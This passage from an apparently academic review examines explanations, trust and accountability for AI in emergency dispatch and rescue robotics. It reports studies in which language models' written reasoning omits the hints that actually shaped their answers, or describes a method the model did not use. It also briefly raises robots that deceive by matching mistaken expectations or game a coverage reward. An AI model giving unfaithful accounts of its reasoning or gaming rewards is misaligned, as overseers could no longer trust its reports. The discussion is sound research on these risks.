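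A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose software gives a calm caller a score of 32, and calls below 40 go to the low-priority queue. The software can find a counterfactual by altering the recorded facts until the score reaches 40. Adding chest pain would raise the score enough, but so would changing the caller's voice from calm to distressed, if that adds 10 points. Both counterfactuals are true of the software. The first makes the ranking look sensible, while the second reveals a dangerous flaw, and a dispatcher who sees only one would not know about the other.

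A language model writes a rationale by generating likely text from the transcript and the ranking. This process does not ensure that the words match the calculation behind the score. In this case the rationale leaves out the calm voice and cites indigestion, which did not affect the score. It is also the easiest of the four to read and sounds most like a colleague, so the dispatcher may well find it the most convincing.

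### Persuasive and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually caused the output, and persuasive if it makes someone more willing to accept that output. The rationale about indigestion could be persuasive without being faithful. A complete list of the software's calculations would be faithful, but no dispatcher could use it.

Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one input and leaving the rest alone. For example, they could replay the call with the same words in a distressed voice. If the score rises by 10 points, the voice affected it, and an explanation that omits the voice is at best incomplete.

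Similar tests on language models have given poor results. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

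*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues on another Anthropic team, traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how it had done so, it described a different method, carrying the one, as taught in school.

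These models are more than a year old, and neither study involved emergency calls. Newer models may give more faithful accounts, but a service should not assume so without testing its own. If a caller mentions that a neighbour suspects indigestion, a model might lower the call's priority because of that remark and then write a rationale that cites only the symptoms. A dispatcher can still use the rationale as a list of claims to check with the caller, but factors it omits may also have affected the ranking.

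### The Delft rescue experiments

Verhagen tested whether adding reasons improves teamwork in a simulated rescue. In an online experiment, 72 people each worked with a virtual robot to find eight injured victims and carry them to safety within ten minutes. The robot came in four versions, which followed the same rules but communicated differently:

- The silent version only asked for help when it needed it.
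- The transparent version reported its actions, findings and suggestions.
- The explainable version added a reason to each report. For example, it suggested that the person fetch a distant victim because people could move faster.
- The adaptive version gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

Everyone did the task twice. In one round, the person and the robot had four victims each and could work almost separately. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. Verhagen paused each round twice to ask what the robot had done, where it was and what it could not do. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

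| Version of the robot | Working almost separately | Depending on each other |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

When the person and the robot worked almost separately, people with any of the three communicating robots knew much more about their robot than people with the silent one. When they depended on each other, only people with the explainable version knew significantly more than people with the silent one. The gap of 12 percentage points between the explainable and transparent versions was not statistically significant, but with 18 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

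People trusted the communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better, but adding reasons to the reports had no detectable further effect on either. The way the robot communicated also had no detectable effect on workload or team performance. Requiring teammates to depend on each other raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4 on a 100-point scale and lowered both trust and performance.

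Reasons did seem to affect how people divided the work. People with the explainable or adaptive robot left more of the victims they had found for the robot to rescue than people with the silent robot did. This may have been good coordination, since the robot carried out its tasks correctly, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether people would have relied on the robot if it had given reasons for a mistake.

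In a second experiment, 72 people supervised simulated firefighting robots. The robots predicted how morally sensitive each decision was and used the prediction to either make the decision themselves or leave it to the person. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a SHAP chart of what had raised or lowered the prediction, or a list of the possible consequences of each option.

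Neither the explanations nor the list of consequences detectably affected trust in the robots' ability or morals. However, the type of explanation affected how often people overrode a robot's choice of who should decide, and the list of consequences led people to accept more moral responsibility. A questionnaire that measured only trust would not have detected either effect.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

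An explanation supports appropriate trust only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. Verhagen cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies test their explanations on people to see whether they work. Those that do often find that explanations make people accept more advice, both good and bad.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged product reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether or not it was correct, but people did no better with explanations than when they saw only the system's confidence.

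*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people who used a language model's responses to answer factual questions. Explanations supporting the model's answers increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

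A rise in average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose software ranks 80 of 100 calls correctly and 20 wrongly. Without explanations, dispatchers accept 70% of the correct rankings and half of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%. If dispatchers who reject a ranking always choose the opposite priority, correct decisions rise from 66 to 78, but dispatchers also accept 14 wrong rankings instead of 10. If those extra four are heart attacks in the low-priority queue, the explanations may have done more harm than good.

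Explanations work better when they make advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the suggested exit much easier than solving the maze. They helped little when people could easily find the exit themselves.

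This fits emergency work better than a general claim that explanations build or destroy trust. A dispatcher can ask again if an alert appears because the caller said the patient was unconscious, but when the alert comes from a pattern across hundreds of words, a chart of those words gives the dispatcher nothing to check in time. However, the mazes carried no danger, and a maze exit is easier to verify than a diagnosis.

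An agent could also explain how far to trust it. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) explores agents whose explanations address their own trustworthiness, so that people can adjust their reliance. The call-ranking software, for example, might add a warning that it often underrates heart attacks without chest pain. The warning would help only if it were accurate, so the problem of faithfulness applies here too.

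Working with a system may teach people about its limits too. In a third experiment, Verhagen had 80 people carry out a simulated rescue with an agent that at one point gave wrong advice. People's trust followed the agent's trustworthiness most closely in teams that carried out some actions jointly. The experiment varied how people worked with the agent but not what it explained, so it cannot show whether people learn more from working with an agent or from its explanations.

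### The assessment of Copenhagen's alerts

Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers received cardiac arrest alerts from an AI system that gave no reasons for them. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues examined the system in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), after the city began using it routinely in autumn 2020. About 30 people from fields such as ethics, law, medicine and computer science worked through scenarios of how it is used. They described their concerns in their own words, then matched them to the European Commission expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Four smaller groups worked separately before agreeing on ten ethical issues and nine tensions between values.

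To avoid conflicts of interest, the assessors had no direct contact with the company that built the software, and they did not see the details of its model. They worked with the Copenhagen researchers who had commissioned and tested the software, so the assessment was only partly independent. The 2021 article is a first report, and the team had not yet verified the claims it collected.

The researchers told the assessors how a typical alert arises. The software looks for patterns in the transcribed questions and answers. If the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest goes up. If the caller then mentions blue lips, the estimate rises again and the alert appears. The dispatcher sees the alert but isn't shown the two answers that triggered it.

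Zicari and colleagues suggest that this lack of reasons, together with limited training, may have contributed to the dispatchers' lack of trust. This is only one of their hypotheses. Others include too many false alarms and an alert that failed to convey urgency.

Disagreement is also harder to justify when the software gives no reasons for an alert. The assessors write that a dispatcher who ignores a correct alert will have to explain why. During the trial, dispatchers had instructions to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The answers could give a dispatcher good grounds for ignoring the alert, but she could not tell whether the software had misrecognized a word.

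The assessors propose teaching dispatchers how such software produces false alerts and giving them a simple guide to when not to rely on it. They heard, for example, that it missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was in another room, did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. A dispatcher could use that information immediately, although it does not explain any particular alert.

They also want an account of the value judgements in the design. The developers chose to catch more cardiac arrests and accept more false alarms, because they considered a missed arrest far more harmful than a false alarm. The assessors found no justification for the exact balance between the two. This choice affects every alert the dispatchers see, but even an accurate list of the words behind an alert would not reveal it.

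### A short cue now and a fuller account later

During a call, an explanation has to be readable at a glance and point to something the dispatcher can do. A Copenhagen alert might read "Unconscious, blue lips: check breathing". The dispatcher could then notice at once if the software had misheard. The words would have to come from the inputs that triggered the alert, because an explanation that merely sounded medical could make a false alert more convincing. No one has yet tested such an explanation in Copenhagen.

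An explanation also has to arrive in time to act on it. Verhagen and the Rotterdam fire brigade designed a system for a firefighting robot that proposes its next destination and gives a reason, so the firefighter can object before the robot reaches the wrong room. An explanation after the search would help the crew learn, but by then the robot would have lost time going to the wrong room.

Verhagen's adaptive robot shows one way to shorten explanations under pressure. It did about as well as the fully explainable robot, but the experiment found no added workload from full explanations that shorter ones could have reduced. Participants read messages in a game, without a frightened caller on the line, so a dispatcher might benefit more from shorter explanations.

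The fuller account belongs in the debriefing, when staff have more time. They could replay the low-priority call from the invented case, examine the attribution, several counterfactuals and the points at which the score changed, and discover that the caller's voice had affected the ranking. This would help them understand why the software ranked the call as it did, but to judge whether the ranking was right, they would also need to know what happened to the patient. Zicari and colleagues found that Copenhagen had no structured way for ambulance crews to give dispatchers feedback.

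A fuller explanation can mislead, because people who know the outcome can easily find a story to fit it. A language model that writes its explanation after the ambulance crew reports a heart attack may do the same. The service should save the inputs and the original explanation at the time of the call, and label anything the software generates later as such.

### Accuracy or explanation when seconds count

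Some argue that a service should check whether a system is accurate before considering how well it explains its outputs. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. By the same logic, a dispatcher with ten seconds needs to know how often an alert is right and what to do about it, and would waste that time on even a good explanation of a poor alert.

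Zicari and colleagues raise, but do not endorse, the more radical possibility that dispatchers should have to follow the software's alerts. If the software detects more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, letting them ignore its alerts may lead to avoidable deaths. But requiring them to follow every alert would mean many more emergency ambulance runs.

The Copenhagen trial also suggests that accurate software is not enough, because dispatchers got no clear benefit from an accurate model. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, and the equivalent for an alert is a trial of dispatchers using it.

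The software's average accuracy may not apply to a particular call, and an explanation can sometimes reveal this. If the explanation shows that a calm voice lowered the score, the dispatcher has a specific reason to disregard the ranking. Often a warning would work just as well. A dispatcher who knows that the software misses more cardiac arrests when the caller is in a different room from the patient does not need to know how it weighs each word.

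Explanations may be more valuable to the people who maintain a system. An early version of the Copenhagen software used background sounds as well as words. The sounds of passing buses and scraping chairs resembled the gasping breaths of a patient in cardiac arrest and set off false alarms. Once the researchers and developers understood this, they made the software ignore background noise. Accuracy figures alone would have shown too many false alarms, but not what to change.

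A service may not always have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Zicari and colleagues class this choice as a true dilemma that any AI system for this task would face, because explainable systems may be less accurate. This is an assumption, since they did not compare the Copenhagen model with a simpler one. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes that the trade-off is generally necessary. Her argument is strongest for data with clearly defined fields, such as age and blood pressure, and weaker for raw speech. A service could still use a complex model to transcribe the call and a short, readable scoring rule to rank it, then test whether this reduced accuracy.

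There is a strong case for putting accuracy ahead of explanation in a cardiac arrest alert, provided the service has tested the alert with its dispatchers and on the kinds of calls they receive. A commander after an earthquake has no such test results to rely on, and needs to know whether the software's advice on where to search is based on yesterday's satellite image, a count of emergency calls or an old census. Each of these sources can be wrong in ways that a crew on the ground could check.

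## Explicability in robot planning and in ethics

In robot planning, a system is explicable if it behaves as an observer expects, while the ethical principle of explicability combines intelligibility with accountability. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, a search robot may take exactly the route its commander expects although nobody knows how its software chose that route, and a well-documented robot with a named person in charge may still surprise everyone who watches it.

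### The plan an observer expects

The planning sense of explicability comes largely from Subbarao Kambhampati and his collaborators at Arizona State University. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) imagine a robot that can darken a room by closing the blinds, switching off the lights or breaking the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be easiest for a robot that has difficulty moving around, but a person who does not know about this difficulty will find it bizarre.

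Their account uses two models. The robot's model describes the state of the world, the robot's goal, the actions it can take and what each one costs. The human's model of the robot is what a person believes about those same things. The robot plans with its own model and the person judges the plan by theirs, so a good plan can look strange wherever the models differ. To avoid this, the robot looks for the plan π with the lowest value of

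cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′)

Here cost(π) is the plan's cost in the robot's model, π′ is the plan the person expects, and dist measures how far apart the two plans are. The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot accepts to stay close to π′. If α is 0, the expected plan has no effect on the robot's choice.

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) combines three measures of the distance between a robot's plan and the plan a person expects. The simplest compares the actions in the two plans. Suppose a commander expects a robot to enter a building, take the corridor and photograph a room, but the robot enters, takes a detour and photographs the room. The plans contain four different actions and share two of them, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

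This measure ignores the order of actions. In one of the researchers' examples, a self-driving car changes lanes before switching on its indicator. The actions are the same as in the expected plan, so the distance is 0, although the behaviour would confuse other drivers. The other two measures can detect the difference, because they compare the situations each plan passes through and how each action makes the next one possible.

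The robot also has to estimate what people expect. Zhang and colleagues used labelled example plans to train a model to predict which task each action seems to serve. An action that nobody can link to a task counts as inexplicable. When 13 people watched videos of a robot stacking blocks, they could link 97.3% of the actions to the task if the robot planned to be explicable, compared with 77.8% if it only minimised the plan's cost.

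In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) object that an observer can recognise the purpose of an action without having expected it. A commander may see that a robot is clearing rubble and still wonder why it is doing so now.

### Correcting the observer's model

A robot can also keep its plan and change what the person believes, which is called model reconciliation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot give the person the smallest set of corrections that makes its plan the best one in the person's model too.

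One example is a robot called Fetch, which can topple if it drives with its arm stretched out. To prevent this, it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before moving. Someone who thinks Fetch can simply drive off will see this as wasted effort. The smallest explanation corrects that person on one point, that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves. It leaves out the lowered body because, once the person knows about the arm, the plan already looks best to them.

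A minimal explanation can stop justifying a robot's plan when the person learns something else. Suppose a robot has convinced a commander that a detour is the fastest way through a building. It later mentions that a courtyard wall has collapsed, and the commander now thinks the robot should have cut across the courtyard. The robot knew the courtyard was flooded but had no reason to say so before. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer explanation that stays valid whatever other corrections follow.

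Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, tested a program that searches for a plan and its explanation together. On six planning puzzles, it took 1 to 45 seconds when the two models differed in two respects, but with ten differences the slowest puzzle took 93 minutes. Newer software may be much faster, but a rescue robot might still do better to send a slightly longer explanation immediately.

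*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method also assumes that the robot knows the human's model. In a rescue, the robot may have the map that the commander received at the start but not know what a firefighter has since reported by radio. It could then explain something the commander already knows and omit the fact that would resolve the confusion.

### A blocked corridor

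Suppose a commander sends a robot to photograph a room at the far end of a damaged building. In the corridor, the robot has detected rubble that it can climb over slowly, but the commander does not know the rubble is there.

| Route | Commander's estimate | Robot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Detour | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The commander expects the robot to use the corridor, which would take 15 minutes longer than the detour. Let the corridor have a distance of 0 from the expected plan and the detour a distance of 1. The corridor then scores 40 and the detour 25 + α. The robot takes the corridor only if α is above 15, meaning that avoiding a surprise to the commander counts for more than a 15-minute delay.

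Alternatively, the robot can take the detour and report the blockage. This one correction is enough, because the detour also looks best to the commander once the commander's estimate for the corridor rises to 40 minutes. A vague report of "some rubble" might not be enough, because the corridor would still look faster than the detour if the commander guessed that it would now take 20 minutes.

Reporting is better as long as it takes less than 15 minutes of the team's time, and a short message almost always does. If the rubble increased the time through the corridor to only 27 minutes, the expected route would add just two minutes. A commander handling several emergencies might then prefer the robot to keep to it.

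The case for the expected route is also stronger when the robot cannot explain itself. Suppose a weak radio link carries the robot's position and a stop command, but no messages about the map. A commander who sees the unexplained detour may stop the robot to find out what is wrong, adding 20 minutes. If the probability of a stop is p, the detour takes 25 + 20p minutes on average, which is longer than the corridor's 40 minutes only if p is above 75%. The corridor might worry the commander too, since the robot would spend 40 minutes on a crossing that should take 10.

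In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, the robot weighs both options at once by minimising the number of corrections plus α times the extra cost of its plan. In the example, the corridor scores 15α and the detour with one correction scores 1, so the robot explains itself if α is above 1/15. A higher α favours explanation here, but favours the expected route in Zhang's formula.

Chakraborti and colleagues demonstrated the method on a real Fetch robot in a mock disaster. The route its supervisor expected was impassable, so even the plan closest to expectations needed one correction and required the robot to clear some rubble. The robot's optimal plan went through a gap left by a collapsed wall and needed three corrections.

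The smallest explanation may also leave out what matters most for safety. Suppose the corridor contains both rubble and leaking gas, and either would be reason enough for the detour. Reporting only the rubble satisfies the definition, but the commander, unaware of the gas, might send a crew to clear it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest explanations and that users do not value them equally. A rescue service should therefore require its robots to report anything that could harm people, whether or not it helps to justify the route.

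### Experiments with mock rescues

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain and understand plans in this way. In the first of two studies, 22 people played the part of a robot in a damaged building. Each had to justify 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map.

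Most participants who were not told to be brief marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest explanation that made the route look best. Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added written comparisons with other routes. A commander might likewise want to know how much longer the alternative route would take.

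In the second study, 27 people played a commander who saw a robot's route on a map that might be out of date. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether the route was the best one or merely workable, and lost 20 for a mistake and 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged the route correctly. Participants asked much less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but they still did so about a third of the time, which suggests that even an expected plan takes effort to check.

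The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that matched the participant's expectations needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, nearly three times as high. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. These ratios depend on the maps the researchers chose, so they do not predict how much a real robot would save by explaining itself.

The figures on how often people asked for explanations should also be read with caution. The paper reports 382 cases that required explanations, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324 routes.

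Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. The researchers had threatened a penalty of 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but none of the routes was impossible. The study therefore shows that people can use correct map updates to judge sound plans, but not whether they would notice a bad plan or a false update, which a test of appropriate trust would need to measure.

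### Legibility and predictability

The commander in these examples knows the robot's goal. A firefighter who meets a drone in a courtyard may not, and may want to know which window it is heading for. Legibility is how well a robot's behaviour reveals its goal to someone watching. In planning research, predictability is how easily someone who knows the goal can tell what the robot will do next.

Chakraborti and colleagues show that a robot's behavior can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. If two equally short routes lead around a building, either would be explicable, but the commander cannot predict which one the robot will take. If the robot enters a tunnel with a single exit, its next moves are predictable even if nobody understands why it went in. Researchers on robot motion use "predictable" to describe the most efficient path to a known goal, which is closer to what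 planners call explicable.

The most efficient path may not be legible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of two targets side by side. A straight path towards them is efficient but leaves it unclear which target the robot will choose, while curving early to one side takes longer but reveals the choice sooner. A common legibility score averages the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal during the motion, giving more weight to early moments.

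Suppose a drone is flying to the left-hand window of a pair, and a firefighter guesses its goal at three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If the drone takes a straight path, the firefighter gives the left window probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, for a score of (1.5 + 1 + 0.9)/6 ≈ 0.57. If it takes a longer, curved path, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 1, for a score of (2.1 + 1.8 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.82. The longer flight is worthwhile if it gives the crew time to step out of the way, but probably not if the courtyard is empty.

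### When expected behaviour hides a fault

If the robot climbs over the rubble because the commander expects it to use the corridor, the commander's map stays wrong. A crew that later needs to leave by the corridor may plan on 10 minutes and find it blocked, which is more dangerous than the commander being surprised by the robot's route.

A robot's plan can match people's expectations even when its goal does not. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot may achieve the expected goal only in the course of pursuing a different one. For example, a robot whose software rewards it for covering ground could follow the expected search route but check each room too briefly to find anyone. Kulkarni and colleagues mention deception by conforming to people's mistaken expectations as a subject for future research.

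People may also ask fewer questions when a robot behaves as they expect. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) observes that people demand fewer explanations from those they trust, and warns that a misleading explanation can satisfy users if it fits what they want to hear. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion increased trust. If expected behaviour raises trust and trust reduces checking, a robot's faults could go unnoticed for longer.

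That is a plausible risk, but none of these experiments tested it. Researchers could do so by giving two groups of commanders robots with the same failing sensor. The first group's robot would move as they expect, and the second group's would move less predictably. If the first group took longer to notice the fault, explicable behaviour would have made over-trust worse. But the first group might notice it sooner, because a deviation stands out more when a robot otherwise behaves as expected.

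A service can reduce the risk by separating the choice of route from the duty to report. The robot may keep to the corridor when that helps the team, but it should still report the rubble. Kulkarni and colleagues also suggest that a robot could behave unexpectedly on purpose to draw attention to something. A robot that stops abruptly at a doorway might alert a crew to gas faster than a message on a tablet, if the crew has learned what the stop means.

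### Explicability as an ethical principle

A crew can know what behaviour to expect from a robot without knowing who is responsible if it misses a survivor. The ethical principle of explicability includes that question of responsibility. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of principles for AI and found that they largely fitted four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly). They added explicability as a fifth. It combines intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

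Explicability was added as a fifth ethical principle because the other four depend on it. A fire service needs some understanding of how a search robot works to tell whether the robot does more good than harm and to decide which choices to leave to it. A family whose relative the robot overlooked cannot seek justice without knowing whom to hold responsible.

The European Commission's expert group made explicability one of four principles in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Zicari and colleagues later applied the guidelines to Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. The guidelines call for open communication about a system's capabilities and purpose, and for explanations of its decisions as far as possible. They allow other measures, such as keeping records for an audit, when nobody can explain an output. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious an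 error would be.

The guidelines link accountability mainly to fairness. Dacon (2023), in *Are You Worthy of My Trust?*, likewise places accountability under fairness, and places explainability and transparency under explicability. A service should therefore ask whether a supplier that calls its robot "explicable" means that someone is answerable for it, that its outputs come with reasons, or only that it moves as people expect.

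### Robbins's objection

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a general requirement for AI to be explicable is a mistake. In his view, a decision needs explaining because of the harm it could do, whether a person or a machine makes it. Abandoning a search needs a justification whoever decides it, while choosing which drone battery to charge first does not. Requiring all AI to be explicable would therefore sacrifice useful systems for no moral gain.

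The European guidelines already address much of this point, because how much explicability they require depends on the stakes. It may also matter that a machine makes the decision. Colleagues can question a commander about an odd decision the same evening, but a faulty program can repeat an error in every city that uses it before anyone questions it.

Robbins next argues that an explanation of a harmful decision helps only if people can judge whether the system relied on acceptable considerations. To do that, they must already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know this, he argues, they can write those considerations into ordinary software and do not need a system that learns its own rules from data. The catch in his title is that people who can use an explanation do not need the opaque AI that the principle is meant to govern.

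People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. The Copenhagen researchers did not need a complete theory of cardiac arrest to see that the sound of a passing bus should not set off an alert. People can also know what is relevant without knowing how to detect it or how much weight to give it. A commander knows that rubble is a good reason to avoid a corridor, but could not write a program that recognises rubble in a dark, smoky video image.

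These replies do not entirely remove the difficulty. If a robot lists rubble, smoke and battery charge as its reasons for ending a search, all three are acceptable, but the list does not show whether the robot weighed them correctly. An explanation can expose an unacceptable reason more easily than it can prove a decision right. To judge whether the robot decides well, an emergency service also needs to test how often such decisions turn out well.

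The catch also applies only to intelligibility. Suppose a service accepts Robbins's argument and uses an opaque but well-tested program to choose which building a robot searches first. If the robot goes to an empty warehouse while people are trapped next door, someone still has to answer for the decision to rely on the program.

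## Accountability for what the system does

Suppose a drone flies through a burning warehouse and its software reports that the ground floor is clear of fire. The incident commander sends in two firefighters. But a fire is burning behind a metal partition, where the drone's thermal camera cannot detect it, and one of the firefighters is severely burned. The commander gave the order, the fire service bought the drone and a company trained its software. Under the principle of explicability, someone should answer for the mistake, but the principle does not specify who, who may question them or what happens if their answer is unsatisfactory.

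### Actors and forums

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. After the warehouse fire, the commander might have to answer to an internal inquiry, a safety inspectorate and a court. The manufacturer would answer to other forums, including the fire service as its customer.

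*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes an accountability process with three phases. The actor gives an account, the two sides debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement and decides on any sanction or remedy. An inquiry that received the commander's written report but could not question the commander would complete only the first phase. Remedies include correcting the failure, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Disciplining the commander would give the burned firefighter only one of these four. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that consequences can also be positive. For example, an inquiry might clear the commander's name.

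People also use "accountable" as praise for an organisation. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A drone company may document its work carefully and reply to every complaint, but the injured firefighter has little protection if no forum can compel the company to answer.

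Several related terms describe only part of this relationship, and researchers use them inconsistently. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability across 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. The table gives one workable set of meanings.

| Term | Meaning | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A duty to do a task, or a causal or moral link to its outcome | The drone operator had a duty to check the camera, and the company's training data contributed to the wrong report |
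| Answerability | An obligation to give an account on request | The commander must explain why the crew went in |
| Liability | Legal exposure to consequences, such as paying damages | The fire service may owe the firefighter compensation |
| Traceability | The ability to follow an outcome back through records | Investigators can find the images behind the report |
| Accountability | An obligation to answer to a forum that can judge and impose consequences | An inspectorate questions the service and can order it to stop using the drone |

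Publishing records creates accountability only if someone can demand an explanation or impose a consequence. A fire service could publish records of every drone flight and still refuse to explain why it bought a drone that nobody had tested in warehouses.

Firefighting trials suggest that drones make these relationships less clear. Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting*, applied Bovens's framework to two field trials and found substantial uncertainty about who was accountable, partly because the drones' role in the hierarchy was unclear. New kinds of interaction between people and drones raised further issues. At the warehouse, the commander might think the drone has checked the floor, while the operator expects the commander to judge its images. Each would then assume that the other had considered the partition. Trials can expose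 such confusion but cannot show how a court would resolve it after an injury.

Cranefield and Oren want software to both give and demand explanations for actions. In their hypothetical earthquake, a supply robot arrives late and its human operator asks why. The robot replies that it hit an unmapped obstacle, and that its rules did not allow it to request a new map because the existing one was only two hours old. The operator tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. When several drones later break down, the operator has to explain to a supervisor why nobody consulted a technician.

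The robot's answers are useful, but the robot cannot face real consequences. Developers can program it to prioritize tasks for which it might be penalized, which may improve its performance, but an injured person would hardly regard a lower score in the robot's software as a consequence. The operator can face real consequences, and is the forum when questioning the robot but the actor when answering to a supervisor. A fire commander is in the same position when they question a drone operator and then answer to an inquiry.

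### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning systems can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap*, and Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
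2. A learning system derives its behaviour from data, so its makers and users cannot fully control or predict its outputs.
3. Some harms therefore result from outputs that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
4. The system is not to blame either, because it cannot understand blame or suffer punishment.
5. Nobody is to blame for these harms, even when they resemble harms for which people would normally blame someone.

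The weakest step in the argument is the one from unpredictable outputs to unforeseeable harm. Suppose tests show that the drone misses one hidden fire in 20. In 200 buildings with hidden fires, it will miss about ten. Nobody can predict which ten, but a service that sends crews in on the drone's report alone can foresee that some crews will meet a fire. The service controls whether to rely on the report alone, so it can be to blame for taking that risk.

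This reply does not cover every error. If the company tested the drone thoroughly and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem with the partition, perhaps neither the company nor the service was careless. That leaves a real gap in accountability, but a much narrower one than the general unpredictability of AI suggests.

Other critics doubt that such a gap matters much. *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (Königs, 2022) questions whether it is a serious problem that nobody is to blame for some harms. Societies already accept blameless accidents, and they can compensate victims without finding a culprit. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms, some of which still apply when ordinary blame is hard to assign. However, harm caused by a drone differs from an accident such as a lightning strike because a fire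 service chooses whether to use the drone. If a service could escape all scrutiny by buying less predictable software, it would have less reason to buy carefully.

It helps to separate blame from the duty to answer for what happened. Verhagen distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm in advance). Naming an officer on a form does not make them culpable, but a service can require that officer to explain to the public why it chose the drone and what it knew about the drone's limits. That would close the gap in public accountability even if nobody deserved blame for the burns.

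Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people contributed, which researchers call the problem of many hands. The company may have left metal partitions out of its tests, the buyer may not have asked about them, a manager may have shortened the training, and the commander may have been in a hurry. An inquiry that looks for one culprit could clear each of them, even though together they caused the injury.

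### How the nearest person takes the blame

The commander is the easiest person to blame because the radio recording proves they gave the order. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can blame a human for an automated system's failure when that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

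One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Automation had left them with little practice at flying manually in such conditions. An account that blames only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the automation and the training.

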